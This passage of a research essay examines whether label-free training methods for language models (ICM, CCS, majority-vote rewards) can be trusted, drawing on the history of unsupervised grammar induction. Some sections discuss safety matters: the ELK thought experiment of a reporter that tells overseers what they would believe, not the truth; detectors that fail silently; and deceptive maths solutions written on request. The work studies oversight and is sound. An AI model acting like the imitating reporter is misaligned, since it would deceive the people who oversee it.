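Logical rules can depend on gold labels in practice, although they look like the safest kind of human input because people can state them without knowing any answers. Wen and colleagues describe their rule for TruthfulQA as "two different answers cannot both be true", but the rule in the experiments used gold labels to decide which answers had to get the same label and which had to get different ones. Shrivastava and colleagues found this leak.

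If a question has five answers, there are 32 ways to label them true or false. The rule as described permits six of these, because at most one answer can be true. The rule used in the experiments permits only two, the correct labelling and its exact opposite, so it supplies four of the five bits of information needed to label the answers.

The model then only has to choose between two options. If it judges each answer correctly 70% of the time, and its errors are independent, choosing the option that fits most of its five judgements raises accuracy to 84%, although the model is no better at judging each answer. The rule may also help when all the answers to a question are false. The two permitted labellings are then "all true" and "all false", and if the answers obviously contradict each other, "all true" is likely to be harder for the model to predict.

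It is unclear how much the leak contributed to ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA, but it probably explains a minor part of the score, since results on this dataset were only moderately worse when Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule. The leak was easy to miss because they had guarded against leaks by running ICM on files without gold labels. But the rule uses identifiers that group the answers, and the files presumably still contained those.

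This leak could not happen on a task that nobody can mark, because there would be no gold labels to build the identifiers from. The leak therefore makes a method look better on a benchmark than it would be in real use.

### Choices that depend on known answers

CCS finds a direction in the model's activations but doesn't determine which end means "true". Settling this takes a single bit of information, but the wrong choice turns 80% accuracy into 20%. Checking the probe's answers to a few easy questions may be enough. If the probe is 80% accurate on such questions, checking five gives the right choice about 94% of the time. This assumes that the same end means "true" on the hard questions. In the experiment where Alice gave wrong answers about companies, Farquhar and colleagues used only the other topics to choose the end. Almost half the CCS probes were then wrong about companies.

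Researchers also have to choose which layer of the model to read. Canavan and colleagues used the layer on which CCS did best on ordinary maths problems, and identifying that layer required labels. When Wen and colleagues compared CCS with ICM, they used CCS's best layer and best direction on each dataset. This makes ICM's advantage more convincing, but it overstates what CCS could do without labels. They set ICM's weight α without labels, lowering it from 50 to 20 or 30 if the search was too slow.

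Majority voting requires answers that a program can compare. In maths, the program can extract a final number from each response, but as He and colleagues point out, many other tasks have no suitable criterion for a vote. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) proposes rewarding responses to open-ended tasks by their average log-likelihood under a second model. The model being trained cannot earn this reward just by agreeing with itself. But the reward is another form of likelihood, so a mistake that both models learned from human writing could score well.

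The most important labelled choice may be when to stop. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, tested five label-free rewards and found that every run eventually collapsed. They therefore stopped each run when its accuracy on validation questions peaked. The best reward overall was simply a penalty for length:

r = −T / T_max

T is the number of tokens in the response and T_max is the maximum allowed. With this reward, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 63.1%, compared with 62.6% after training on true answers. The reward does not depend on whether the answer is right, and an empty response would receive the highest reward. Shorter reasoning evidently helped up to a point, and the researchers needed labels to find that point. If they saved 100 versions of the model during a run, choosing one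 would use at most 6.6 bits of information from the labels, not much more than Smith used to choose among 18 parsers. Stopping early would not have helped Llama-3.1-8B, which got worse from the beginning with all five rewards.

The table sorts these inputs by whether people could still supply them for a task on which nobody can check the answers.

| Human input | Still available? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Yes, but with few correct answers to such questions |
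| Task description | Yes |
| Contrast pairs | Yes |
| Logical rules | Yes, if people write them without using gold labels |
| Answer format for voting | Only if the task has short, comparable answers |
| Balanced mix of right and wrong examples | No |
| Best prompt wording, probe layer and direction | Only by testing on easier questions |
| Best moment to stop | Only by testing on easier questions |

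The second half of premise 4 therefore holds, but mainly for decisions about how to apply a method. Grammar induction researchers likewise needed labelled trees mainly to choose between repairs.

### Coherence as description length

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work, and it gives pretraining most of the credit. Consider a complete set of answers, one for each question in a collection. Its coherence is the log probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set when it takes the questions one at a time:

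χ = Σₙ log₂ P(aₙ | qₙ, earlier questions and answers)

Here qₙ is the n-th question and aₙ is its answer. Encoding something with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so negated coherence is the number of bits needed to describe the answers to someone who has the model. Maximizing coherence means finding the answers with the shortest description.

The paper illustrates this with sauces. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to each of four combinations without mayonnaise. For either food alone, mayonnaise is the least likely sauce, at 0.30 against 0.35 for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both takes 1.74 bits to describe, while each of the other combinations takes 2.51, so it is the most coherent answer.

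ICM's score differs slightly because ICM predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. If mayonnaise on both foods had a probability of 0.01, describing it would take 6.6 bits, and the other combinations would score higher on coherence. It would still rank first on mutual predictability, because mayonnaise on one food would predict mayonnaise on the other with certainty. Giving every example the same label scores well for the same reason.

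Qiu and colleagues treat coherence as a form of regularization, a penalty on complicated answers that stops a learner from overfitting a small number of labels. Suppose N of the questions, chosen at random, have known answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy on those questions differs from accuracy on the whole collection by at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

With 1,000 labelled questions and δ = 0.05, this is 15 percentage points for answers that take 20 bits to describe and 71 points for answers that take 500. More coherent answers therefore have a better guarantee. But the formula divides by N, so it guarantees nothing without labels.

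Qiu and colleagues count pretraining as the source of supervision, so they call the search for coherent answers unsupervised but the whole pipeline semi-supervised. They conjecture that maximizing coherence alone, under a model that has already learned from labelled data, amounts to maximizing labelled accuracy with the penalty, if the number of unlabelled questions is right. Their argument for this is heuristic.

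Qiu and colleagues prove that, among penalties of this kind, the best worst-case guarantee comes from the prior (the model that assigns the probabilities) closest to the distribution that generated the true answers. They assume that a pretrained model is the closest one available. The theorem also relies on strong assumptions. The order of the questions must not affect the total probability, which is only approximately true of language models, and log₂(1/δ) must be much larger than the description length. For answers that take 100 bits to describe, δ must be far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, so the guarantee is about extraordinarily unlikely outcomes. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a method with the best worst-case bound may perform worse than others in typical cases, and they have not compared theirs with other penalties.

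For tasks beyond human ability, the main question is whether a pretrained model is close to the distribution of true answers or only to what people write. The two mostly agree on questions people have answered well, but elsewhere the model may have learned popular guesses. Qiu and colleagues expect most coherent falsehoods to contradict something in the pretraining data, which would make them less coherent. But they also say that true answers must be more coherent than the model's average set of answers, or the search for coherent answers may settle on false ones. The guarantee disappears if the questions have nothing in common with the pretraining data, so the theory is least reassuring for tasks beyond human ability, where label-free training is most needed.

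### Substitutes for labelled validation

An experiment in the same paper shows roughly how much labels could help in deciding when to stop. A small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems, using its other answers as examples. In the best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, but the peak within each run averaged 45.9%. Part of this ten-point difference is luck, since the highest of 40 noisy scores tends to overstate the model's accuracy. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping when accuracy or readability starts to decline, which assumes that someone can measure them.

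He et al. propose a measure, the Model Collapse Step, for deciding which models are worth training with reinforcement learning. They train a model on majority votes and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of responses that get the same reward from the majority vote as from the true answer.

They tested this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Models that collapsed later gained more on competition problems when trained on true answers. The step at which a model collapsed predicted these gains better than the usual measure, the difference between a model's success rate with 256 attempts and with one. With settings that speed up collapse, finding this step also took 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training on true answers. But three of the models collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195,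 so much of the correlation may come from the difference between these two groups.

He et al. list the measure as requiring no true answers. The training requires none, but computing the collapse step does require them, because reward accuracy is by definition a comparison with true answers. Watching for unanimous votes would not be an adequate replacement, because a model that got everything right would also be unanimous. The measure also doesn't show when to stop training, since accuracy peaks well before nearly all the rewards are wrong. Researchers could still rank models on questions with known answers and hope that the ranking carries over, as Jin and Schuler did with their criterion for choosing grammars.

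Other methods try to postpone the collapse. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), some drop questions on which the votes are too evenly split, and others compare answers to reworded versions of a question. Filtering questions by consistency delayed the collapse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, but a delay does not determine when to stop training.

The sanity checks that Farquhar and colleagues propose are more useful on tasks without known answers. A researcher adds a distracting feature to the prompts, such as Alice's opinion, and measures how often the probe's answers match it. This requires no gold labels because the researcher assigns the opinions at random. On 200 questions, the answers should match Alice's opinion about half the time, give or take 3.5 points, if her opinion doesn't affect the probe. If the probe is detecting her opinion, they will match nearly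 every time. A similar check is to change irrelevant wording and count how many answers change. Both checks can reveal a bad probe, but only if somebody thought to test the distraction that affects it.

Coherence might serve as a check on another model's work. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, along with deceptive solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. But the honest solutions in a group raised each other's probabilities more than the deceptive ones did, and this difference separated the two kinds. The result is encouraging, but GPT-5 wrote the false solutions on request, and a model's unintentional mistakes might be more coherent.

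Easy labelled cases can also be used for training or for choosing between methods. Canavan and colleagues tested whether probes ranked safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. They measured the chance that a random safe sequence scored higher than a random malicious one, where guessing would give 0.5. When at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe, as they might be in practice, no unsupervised method exceeded 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Adding easy labels to the unsupervised objectives was also unreliable. In reply to a reader, Shrivastava and colleagues say that training on easy cases alone works less well when the hard cases are different enough.

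### Why a failure can stay silent

Anyone who reads a model's output can spot some failures without gold labels. In another experiment by Qiu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly revised its answers to 12 science questions and four emotional questions based on its other answers. After 2,048 rounds, it answered the science questions in an emotional style, describing photosynthesis in terms of the "infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". A model that answers 0 to every question is also easy to spot.

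When a method has found a plausible but unintended feature, its training results don't show the mistake. Its training score is good, its answers are confident, and they agree with each other because they all follow the same feature. In supervised learning, somebody would discover the mistake by comparing the answers with held-out labels, but in label-free training nobody has those labels.

Wen and colleagues say that people would still have to check whether a model is interpreting its instructions as intended, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. This works as long as people can recognize a wrong interpretation. They might not be able to in a case Canavan and colleagues describe, where unsupervised methods are used to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If such a detector reported nothing, either the systems would be behaving well or the detector would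 have learned the wrong feature, and its users could not tell which until the harm became visible in some other way.

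## Whether more capable models narrow or widen the gap

Better models might not learn the wrong feature. Premise 5 is that greater capability alone is not enough to prevent this, but the premise is hard to test because "more capable" can mean that the model represents the intended concept more accurately, that training pushes the score closer to its maximum, or that the model represents more of the unintended structures that score well.

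These changes tend to come together, although they have different effects. Suppose a small model scores labels for 100 statements by mutual predictability, which is how well it can predict each label from the others. If it gives each correct label a probability of 0.6, the correct labels score 100 × log 0.6, or about −51. If it can predict the statements' political leaning with a probability of 0.8, labels based on politics score higher, at −22. A larger model might predict the correct labels with a probability of 0.9 and the political ones with 0.95, for scores of −11 and −5. It predicts the correct labels much better than the small model does, but the political labels still score higher, and a better search would only find them more reliably. Greater capability fixes this only if it raises the score of the correct labels above those of the alternatives.

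### Larger grammars

Grammar induction allows a fairly clean test, because researchers can enlarge a grammar without changing the objective or the text. The size of a PCFG is the number of symbols it has for categories of phrases and words. Researchers kept this number small for a long time because the computation needed for parsing grew with its cube.

Yang, Zhao and Tu (2021), in *PCFGs Can Do Better*, found a way to represent grammar rules that takes less computation, and compared a grammar of 90 symbols with one of 750. Average F1 on English newspaper text was 51.4 with the smaller grammar and 57.7 with the larger. As the grammar grew between these sizes, perplexity fell steadily and F1 tended to rise. The largest gain was in verb phrases, of which the parser found 48%, up from 29%.

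The reason the extra symbols helped is unclear. The larger grammar's parses used only tens of its 250 phrase categories. When Yang and colleagues set the rule probabilities directly instead of generating them with neural networks, F1 was only about 30, below the 39.5 from always branching to the right. So having many symbols was not enough by itself, and some of the benefit may have come from easier optimization.

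Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Hardware-Efficient PCFGs with Independent Left and Right Productions*, reached 8,192 phrase categories by making the grammar cruder. An ordinary PCFG has a separate probability for every pair of parts that a phrase can have. A simple PCFG chooses the left and right parts independently:

P(A → B C) = P_left(B | A) · P_right(C | A)

With n categories, this takes about 2n² probabilities instead of n³, or 134 million instead of 550 billion for 8,192 categories. The table compares simple PCFGs with ordinary neural PCFGs and with low-rank PCFGs, an earlier way of saving computation.

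| Grammar | Phrase categories | Perplexity | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural PCFG | 30 | 252.6 | 50.8 |
| Neural PCFG | 128 | 181.1 | 56.7 |
| Simple PCFG | 128 | 231.7 | 51.1 |
| Simple PCFG | 4,096 | 132.5 | 65.1 |
| Simple PCFG | 8,192 | 134.6 | 62.9 |
| Low-rank PCFG | 4,096 | 165.1 | 60.1 |
| Low-rank PCFG | 8,192 | 171.2 | 61.1 |

The seven grammars rank in almost the same order by perplexity as by F1. The agreement is much closer than Smith found among dependency parsers, and it supports the commenter on Steinhardt's essay who expected misspecification to fade as learners improve. Simple PCFGs belong to the restricted family that passed the identifiability test of Hsu and colleagues, which ordinary PCFGs failed. That may have helped, though Liu and colleagues did not test it.

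In English, the gains stopped by 4,096 categories. Doubling the number again left perplexity about the same and lowered F1 by two points, which is within the variation between runs. The best F1 was far below 84.3, the highest score a parser limited to two-way splits can get on this treebank.

Results in other languages were less consistent. In French, the low-rank grammar with 4,096 categories had a lower perplexity than the simple one (356 against 380) but a worse F1 (31 against 38). The neural PCFG, with only 30 phrase categories, scored 45 in French, higher than both. It also beat Yang and colleagues' large grammar, which scored 39 with settings tuned on English trees.

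In all these grammars, the extra capacity could improve word prediction only through the tree. Kim and colleagues' compound PCFG parsed much worse once it could also predict words without the tree, so larger grammars are a favourable case for narrowing the gap.

### Syntax in models that nobody trained to parse

Ordinary language models don't use a tree to predict words, but they learn a good deal of syntax anyway. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for a linear transformation of a model's word vectors that would make the squared distance between two words match the number of links between them in the treebank tree. For the largest version of BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words, trees built from these distances had about 80% of their links right, ignoring direction. The same method got about 60% right for a control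 network with random weights.

This is strong evidence that better prediction can produce better representations of an intended structure. But Hewitt and Manning needed treebank trees to find the transformation. Similarly, a probe trained on labels finds more truth in a model's activations than CCS does. Without labels, a pretrained model has less of an advantage. The simple PCFG, which learned from newspaper text alone, scored slightly higher than the RoBERTa-based parser of Cao, Kitaev and Klein (65.1 against 62.8).

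Lower perplexity also does not guarantee better syntax. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) tested 20 combinations of model type and training-set size on 34 sets of English sentences that probe specific grammatical rules. Models with lower perplexity did not consistently score higher, and the type of model affected scores more than the amount of training text did. But the training sets had at most 40 million words, which is tiny by current standards, so this result is weak evidence of how today's models handle English grammar.

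*Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) tested models of several sizes on "impossible" languages, which break the constraints that make human languages learnable, and found that the large models could learn them. Models with billions of parameters were also about a third as sensitive to low-level disruptions of the language as smaller ones, while their performance stayed stable under disruptions of meaning. The paper interprets this as a shift from learning grammatical rules to learning meaning. If so, larger models have more ways of predicting text, some of which depend less on the grammatical structure that linguists describe.

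### Consistent labels from larger models

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports the best-known scaling result for consistency methods. On TruthfulQA, labels from internal coherence maximization (ICM) did moderately worse than gold labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about as well with the 70-billion-parameter one. Wen and colleagues expected this, since a method that draws out knowledge already in a model should work better when the model contains more of it. But the comparison covers only two model sizes and uses the dataset where the consistency rule leaked gold labels.

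*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to predict the views of particular groups, such as the people of a country or the supporters of a political party. ICM labelled examples for each group, and a model used them to answer new questions as that group would. The tests covered two opinion surveys, preferences between chatbot responses, and open-ended answers to political questions. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on the survey of national opinion was 71.7% using ICM's examples and 71.2% using gold examples. The results on the other three tests were also close.

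Mahbub and colleagues repeated the experiment with two sizes of model from each of three families. On national opinion, the hardest of their tests, only the largest model matched gold labels, and most of the others recovered between half and two-thirds of the gain. The smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of the four tests. These results suggest that the gap narrows with size, but on the preferences between chatbot responses, the smaller model in every family benefited more from ICM than the larger one. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that size matters only when a task is hard for the model, which fits both results. If they are right, a model's capability relative to the task matters more than its capability overall.

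The gains were uneven across groups too. Even with the largest model, the examples did not significantly improve results for Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy for Brazil fell. Mahbub and colleagues think the method is least reliable for people whose views are rare in the pretraining text.

They also altered ICM's labels at random, keeping them just as accurate but making them less coherent, and accuracy on new survey questions fell by about eight points. A model evidently learns more from coherent labels. But if it found a coherent set of labels for the wrong concept, it would presumably learn that concept just as well.

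*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examined whether larger models are better at rejecting a coherent mistake, using small models trained on text that mixed correct and incorrect solutions to arithmetic problems in equal amounts. When the errors were random, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct answers 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% that copying the frequencies in the text would produce. When the errors all followed one false rule, the models showed no preference for the truth at any of four sizes, giving the correct answers 43.5%, 45.8%, 46.4% and 48.8% of the probability.

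Further tests on the smallest model show how easily scattered errors can make a model look truthful. With a single false rule, the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one 47% of the time. With ten false rules, this rose to 90%, even though correct answers received only 39% of the total probability. The correct answer could beat each false answer separately because the false answers split the remaining probability, not because the model had become more truthful. Majority voting benefits from the same effect when a model's mistakes are scattered.

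The experiment shows that a coherent error can survive a 25-fold increase in model size, but the models were very small and the task was artificial. A preference for truth could still emerge at a larger scale, because a large model could connect a false rule to the many facts in pretraining text that contradict it.

### Self-reward at different sizes

The evidence that more capable models widen the gap comes mainly from models trained on their own majority votes. In both pairs of models that He et al. compared, the smaller one stayed stable longer. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical training outlasted its 8-billion-parameter version by about 40 training steps. He et al. suggest that larger models are more sensitive to errors in the rewards and settle on bad solutions faster.

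Two pairs are not much evidence, and the comparison may have favoured the smaller Qwen model because He and colleagues tuned their settings on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and then used them for all the models. The result also casts some doubt on their proposal that late collapse marks a good starting point for training. Taken literally, the proposal would make the 1.7-billion-parameter model a better starting point than the one more than twice its size.

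A simpler explanation is that larger models learn faster from whatever reward they get. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), where the rewards reflected actual success at a task, models with 7 billion parameters learned faster and more steadily than models with 1.5 or 3 billion, and ended with higher success rates. If the reward is a majority vote instead, faster learning can bring the collapse sooner.

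The runs by He and colleagues on 30 competition problems fit this explanation. Self-reward was safe there, and the larger model gained more. The maths model with 7 billion parameters ended 17 points above the accuracy of its original majority vote, while the version with 1.5 billion ended about 12 points above its own (48.9% against 37.3%).

How a model was trained mattered at least as much as its size. Qwen3 models were steadier than Qwen2.5 models of similar size. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the ordinary base model's majority-vote reward reached its maximum by step 180, which suggests that its answers had become unanimous. The reward of a version with extra mathematical training stayed between 0.3 and 0.6. Better representations seem to explain these differences, but newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the cause is hard to isolate.

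### Why a confident model might not collapse

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a theory of which models collapse and why collapse requires many training problems. It imagines N problems with two possible answers each, and one shared parameter that pushes every problem toward the same answer. This could be a bias toward answering 0, for example. If p is the probability of one of the answers and the model takes a vote among three samples, training changes the log-odds of that answer at an average rate proportional to

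F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

F is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so each problem moves toward its own majority answer, as in the sharpening theorem. The effect of the shared parameter depends on how F changes when a problem is pushed slightly toward one answer. When p is between 0.21 and 0.79, training pushes the problem further the same way. Outside that range, where the model is more certain, the change in F weakens the push.

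Training is therefore a race. Each problem gets only 1/N of the training signal, so with more problems each one takes longer to become certain. The shared parameter collects the signal from all of them, so its growth does not slow down. Ding derives a critical number of problems, above which the shared bias wins and the model gives the same answer to all of them:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F])

Here δ is the size of the initial random bias, λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect on each problem, F is the value at the starting probability, and F* is F's maximum, about 0.096. Suppose λ is 0.1 and δ is 0.01. If the model initially gives its preferred answers a probability of 0.62, collapse takes about 900 problems. At 0.73 it takes about 8,000. Above 0.79, no number of problems causes collapse, and in Ding's simulations, models that started above this threshold never collapsed, even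 in much longer training.

This would explain why He and colleagues saw collapse with 512 problems but not with 128. It also suggests that more capable models should be safer, because they are more certain of their answers to any given set of problems. Ding's experiments with a small Transformer support only part of this. Collapse became more common with more problems and with less certain starting models, and removing the shared direction prevented it completely. But the network's internal connections between problems changed during training, so confidence at the start did not guarantee stability. Predictions made from the starting network were no more accurate than guessing that every run would collapse.

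Even where the theory holds, it implies stability but not accuracy, since a confident wrong answer is as stable as a confident right one. Developers also have little reason to train a model on problems it already answers confidently. As models improve, developers will probably choose harder problems, on which the models are undecided again.

There is more direct evidence that improvement helps early in training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* measured misdirection on the same 256 problems before and after 20 steps of majority-vote training. Misdirection fell from 48% to 24% of the length of the true update, so the votes became a better guide as the model improved. The expected direction was right on all five models in the paper, so model size made no visible difference.

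### When a strong model learns from a weak one

In the 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related question about capability, using small models as stand-ins for human supervisors. They trained a weak model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those imperfect labels. They then measured how much of the gap the stronger model closed between the weak model's score and the score the stronger model reaches when trained on true labels. If the weak model scores 60%, training the stronger model on true labels gives 90%, and training it on weak labels gives 84%, it has closed 80% of the gap.

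One of their methods added a label-free term to the training loss:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, weak label) + α · CE(f, f̂)

CE is cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), f is the strong model's predicted probability, and f̂ is that prediction rounded to yes or no. The second part rewards the strong model for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer differs from the weak label. For example, if α is 0.75, the weak label is "true" and the strong model leans toward "false", the loss is lowest when the model gives "true" a probability of 0.25, so the model keeps its own answer. With α = 0, it would learn to copy the label.

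The confidence term worked best when the student was much stronger than its supervisor. On language tasks with a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as the student, it raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training. This is probably the clearest early case of a label-free term becoming more useful as models grow. It helps strong students more because they are usually right when they disagree with a weak supervisor. But it reinforces their mistakes just as much, and no method in the paper worked in every setting.

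The later paper *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes ICM as a special case of this approach that ignores the weak supervision altogether. Ignoring it removes the supervisor's errors, but also the only outside evidence about which concept the supervisor meant. Canavan and colleagues tried adding labels on easy questions, but this did not reliably make up for the lost evidence.

### Two reporters

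The best-known argument that greater capability could widen the gap is a thought experiment in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's model of the event may include the theft, but a person who watches the video sees nothing wrong.

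To find out what information the system has, its developers train a reporter, a component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. A reporter could get all of these cases right either by translating the information in that state into words or by predicting what a person watching the video would believe. The two methods give different answers only when the person would be mistaken, and the developers know of no such cases in the training data.

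A consistency score doesn't separate the two reporters. After the theft, both say that the camera shows a diamond, but the honest one says that the view is blocked and the diamond is gone, while the other says that the view is clear and the diamond is in the vault. Each set of answers is coherent, so both reporters could have a CCS loss of zero, and more data of the same kind cannot break this tie either.

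A weak system might be unable to support either reporter, because it might not notice the theft or be able to predict what a person would believe about the video. A stronger system can do both. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also argue that the honest reporter may become harder to learn as the system improves. If the system represents the world in terms very different from ours, translating those terms takes more work, while predicting a person's beliefs remains about as hard as before.

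Mahbub and colleagues' results suggest that current models already have much of what the second reporter needs, although the researchers prompted the models for people's views rather than the truth.

The thought experiment does not show that training would favor the reporter that imitates people. Real people's beliefs are less tidy than the imagined observer's, and contradict each other and the evidence in many small ways. If large models treat scattered errors as the small arithmetic models did, training should favor the truth over such beliefs. It would not favor the truth over a mistake that people share and that fits with everything else they believe, which is also the kind of mistake people are least able to catch.

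### From small models to frontier models

Most of these comparisons use models very different from those that would need this kind of supervision. The self-reward comparisons use models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, while frontier models are generally much larger and trained differently. Two pairs of small models are too little evidence to predict that a frontier model would collapse sooner. ICM succeeded at 70 billion parameters, but that doesn't show it would match gold labels on questions nobody can answer. The closest test at a commercial scale is the assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which matched its human-supervised counterpart on average. But the task there was to judge helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which people have written about at length.

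Some conclusions do not depend on model size. A majority-vote reward can reach its maximum with wrong answers in a model of any size, and the two reporters can tie in any system able to support them. Size does change which solution training finds, and that effect has to be measured. The test with political statements in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* would suit this purpose, but it used only the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Running it on a series of larger models would show whether they follow the prompt more closely or just separate factual correctness and political leaning more cleanly.

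Premise 5 stands for now, mainly because of the word "alone". On a fixed task, the gap often narrowed as models improved, and in some cases label-free training matched training on gold labels. The premise would be false if this continued on harder tasks until researchers could trust the score without checking it. None of these experiments could show that, because researchers needed gold labels to tell whether a method had caught up. The tasks are also unlikely to stay fixed, because these methods are meant to train models on questions at the limit of their ability.

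## Where the comparison with grammar induction fails

Even if all five premises are roughly right, the differences between language models and the old parsers may matter more than the similarities. Most of these differences make label-free training look more promising than it does from the parsing record alone, but one makes it look worse.

### Knowledge that is already in the model

The parsers had to learn syntax almost from nothing, whereas a pretrained language model has already learned a lot about the tasks it is given. Wen, who introduced ICM with Ankner and others, made the related point in an online discussion that elicitation and scalable oversight are distinct problems. Wen wrote that elicitation methods with few or no labels "definitely have the potential to scale to the superhuman regime".

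Wen's distinction, on the natural reading, is that oversight also covers judging work when nobody can be sure the model knows the answer. Anthropic uses "scalable oversight" more broadly, so the disagreement is partly about words. But the distinction is also real. The DMV parsed badly partly because it could not represent the right trees, and a method that draws out knowledge the model already has doesn't have that problem.

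Elicitation still has to select the right concept, but this is a much smaller task than learning one. Suppose a model has a million concepts, each of which could sort a set of statements into two groups. Picking one takes about 20 bits of information, while labelling 1,000 statements from scratch takes 1,000 bits. A concept unrelated to truth matches a correct label half the time, so if we started with a million such concepts, we would expect an average of about 0.001 to match 30 correct labels. But a concept that matches the truth on 95% of statements has a 21% chance of matching all 30. If people wrote the labels, the concept "what a well-informed person would believe" would match all 30 too.

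Parsing has its own version of elicitation, with the same problem. Jian and Reddy (2022), in *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, extracted trees from BERT's attention, the weights that determine how much each word's representation draws on every other word. Earlier researchers had linked the words with the highest weights. Jian and Reddy point out that these trees need not be syntactic, because a high weight can also mean that two words refer to the same person or have similar meanings. They therefore had BERT suggest substitutes for individual words, such as "figured" for "thought" in "just thought you'd like to know". Substitutes of the right kind leave the syntax unchanged, so averaging the attention over many variants should bring out the syntactic links. On sentences where other words separate a verb from its subject, their method found 79.5% of the links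 between the two, compared with 8.9% for an earlier method.

BERT was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from a better description of what to look for. Anyone who knows syntax could have written that description without parsing a sentence. But Jian and Reddy also used treebank sentences to choose which of BERT's layers to read, and a part-of-speech tagger to keep the substitutes in the right word class.

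With language models, the prompt is supposed to select the concept, but Canavan and colleagues found that most methods picked the most salient feature instead. The online announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* acknowledges that people still have to supply something like a task description or a constitution, because ICM gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves. A note added later says that follow-up experiments raised doubts about whether mutual predictability contributed much to the results. One reader who had been replicating the method thought that consistency and words like "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" in the prompts mattered much more.

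If these doubts are right, Wen's point explains ICM's success well, but that success is due to the pretrained model and the prompt, and is little evidence for the score. So the objection removes one reason for pessimism, that a small model learning from nothing may never represent the right answer. It does not show that a label-free score will select that answer from the others the model represents. One participant in the same discussion said the important test would be a case where an AI knows very well what people want to hear and believes something else.

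### Trees that linguists chose

A parser that disagrees with a treebank may have found a different analysis that some linguists prefer. Abney (1987), in *The English Noun Phrase in Its Sentential Aspect*, argued that the determiner heads the noun phrase. This gives noun phrases the same structure as sentences. In the theory of the time, sentences were headed by inflection, an element that carries tense and agreement. Bruening, in *Selectional Asymmetries between CP and DP*, argues that the determiner is not the head.

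Annotation schemes still differ in how they treat function words. According to *The Grammar Does the Work* (2026), Universal Dependencies makes auxiliaries and prepositions depend on content words, while the related Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies makes them heads. The trees that Jian and Reddy extracted from BERT fit the second convention better.

In *Neutralizing Linguistically Problematic Annotations in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing Evaluation* (2011), Schwartz, Abend and colleagues measured how much such disputes affected parsers' scores. They took three versions of the DMV: a replica of the original, a 2009 version by Shay Cohen and Noah Smith, and a 2010 version by Spitkovsky's group. In each, they reversed a few kinds of link to match the treebank by changing at most 18 of several thousand parameters. The reversed links were all in constructions whose head linguists dispute,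 such as "can eat", "to eat", "in the house" and "John Doe". Schwartz and colleagues also trained the same type of model on treebank trees.

| Parser | Accuracy as trained (%) | After reversing disputed links | Same model type trained on trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DMV | 34.6 | 43.9 | 69.9 |
| Cohen and Smith's version | 39.9 | 54.6 | 69.9 |
| Spitkovsky's version | 41.6 | 54.3 | 69.9 |

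The reversals close between a quarter and a half of the gap between training without trees and training with them. This is a generous estimate of how much conventions explain, because Schwartz and colleagues picked the reversals by hand to raise the scores. The finding still makes earlier comparisons between parsers look less reliable, because researchers were using three different conversions of the Penn Treebank into dependency trees. When Schwartz and colleagues scored one conversion against another, only 85.6% of the heads matched.

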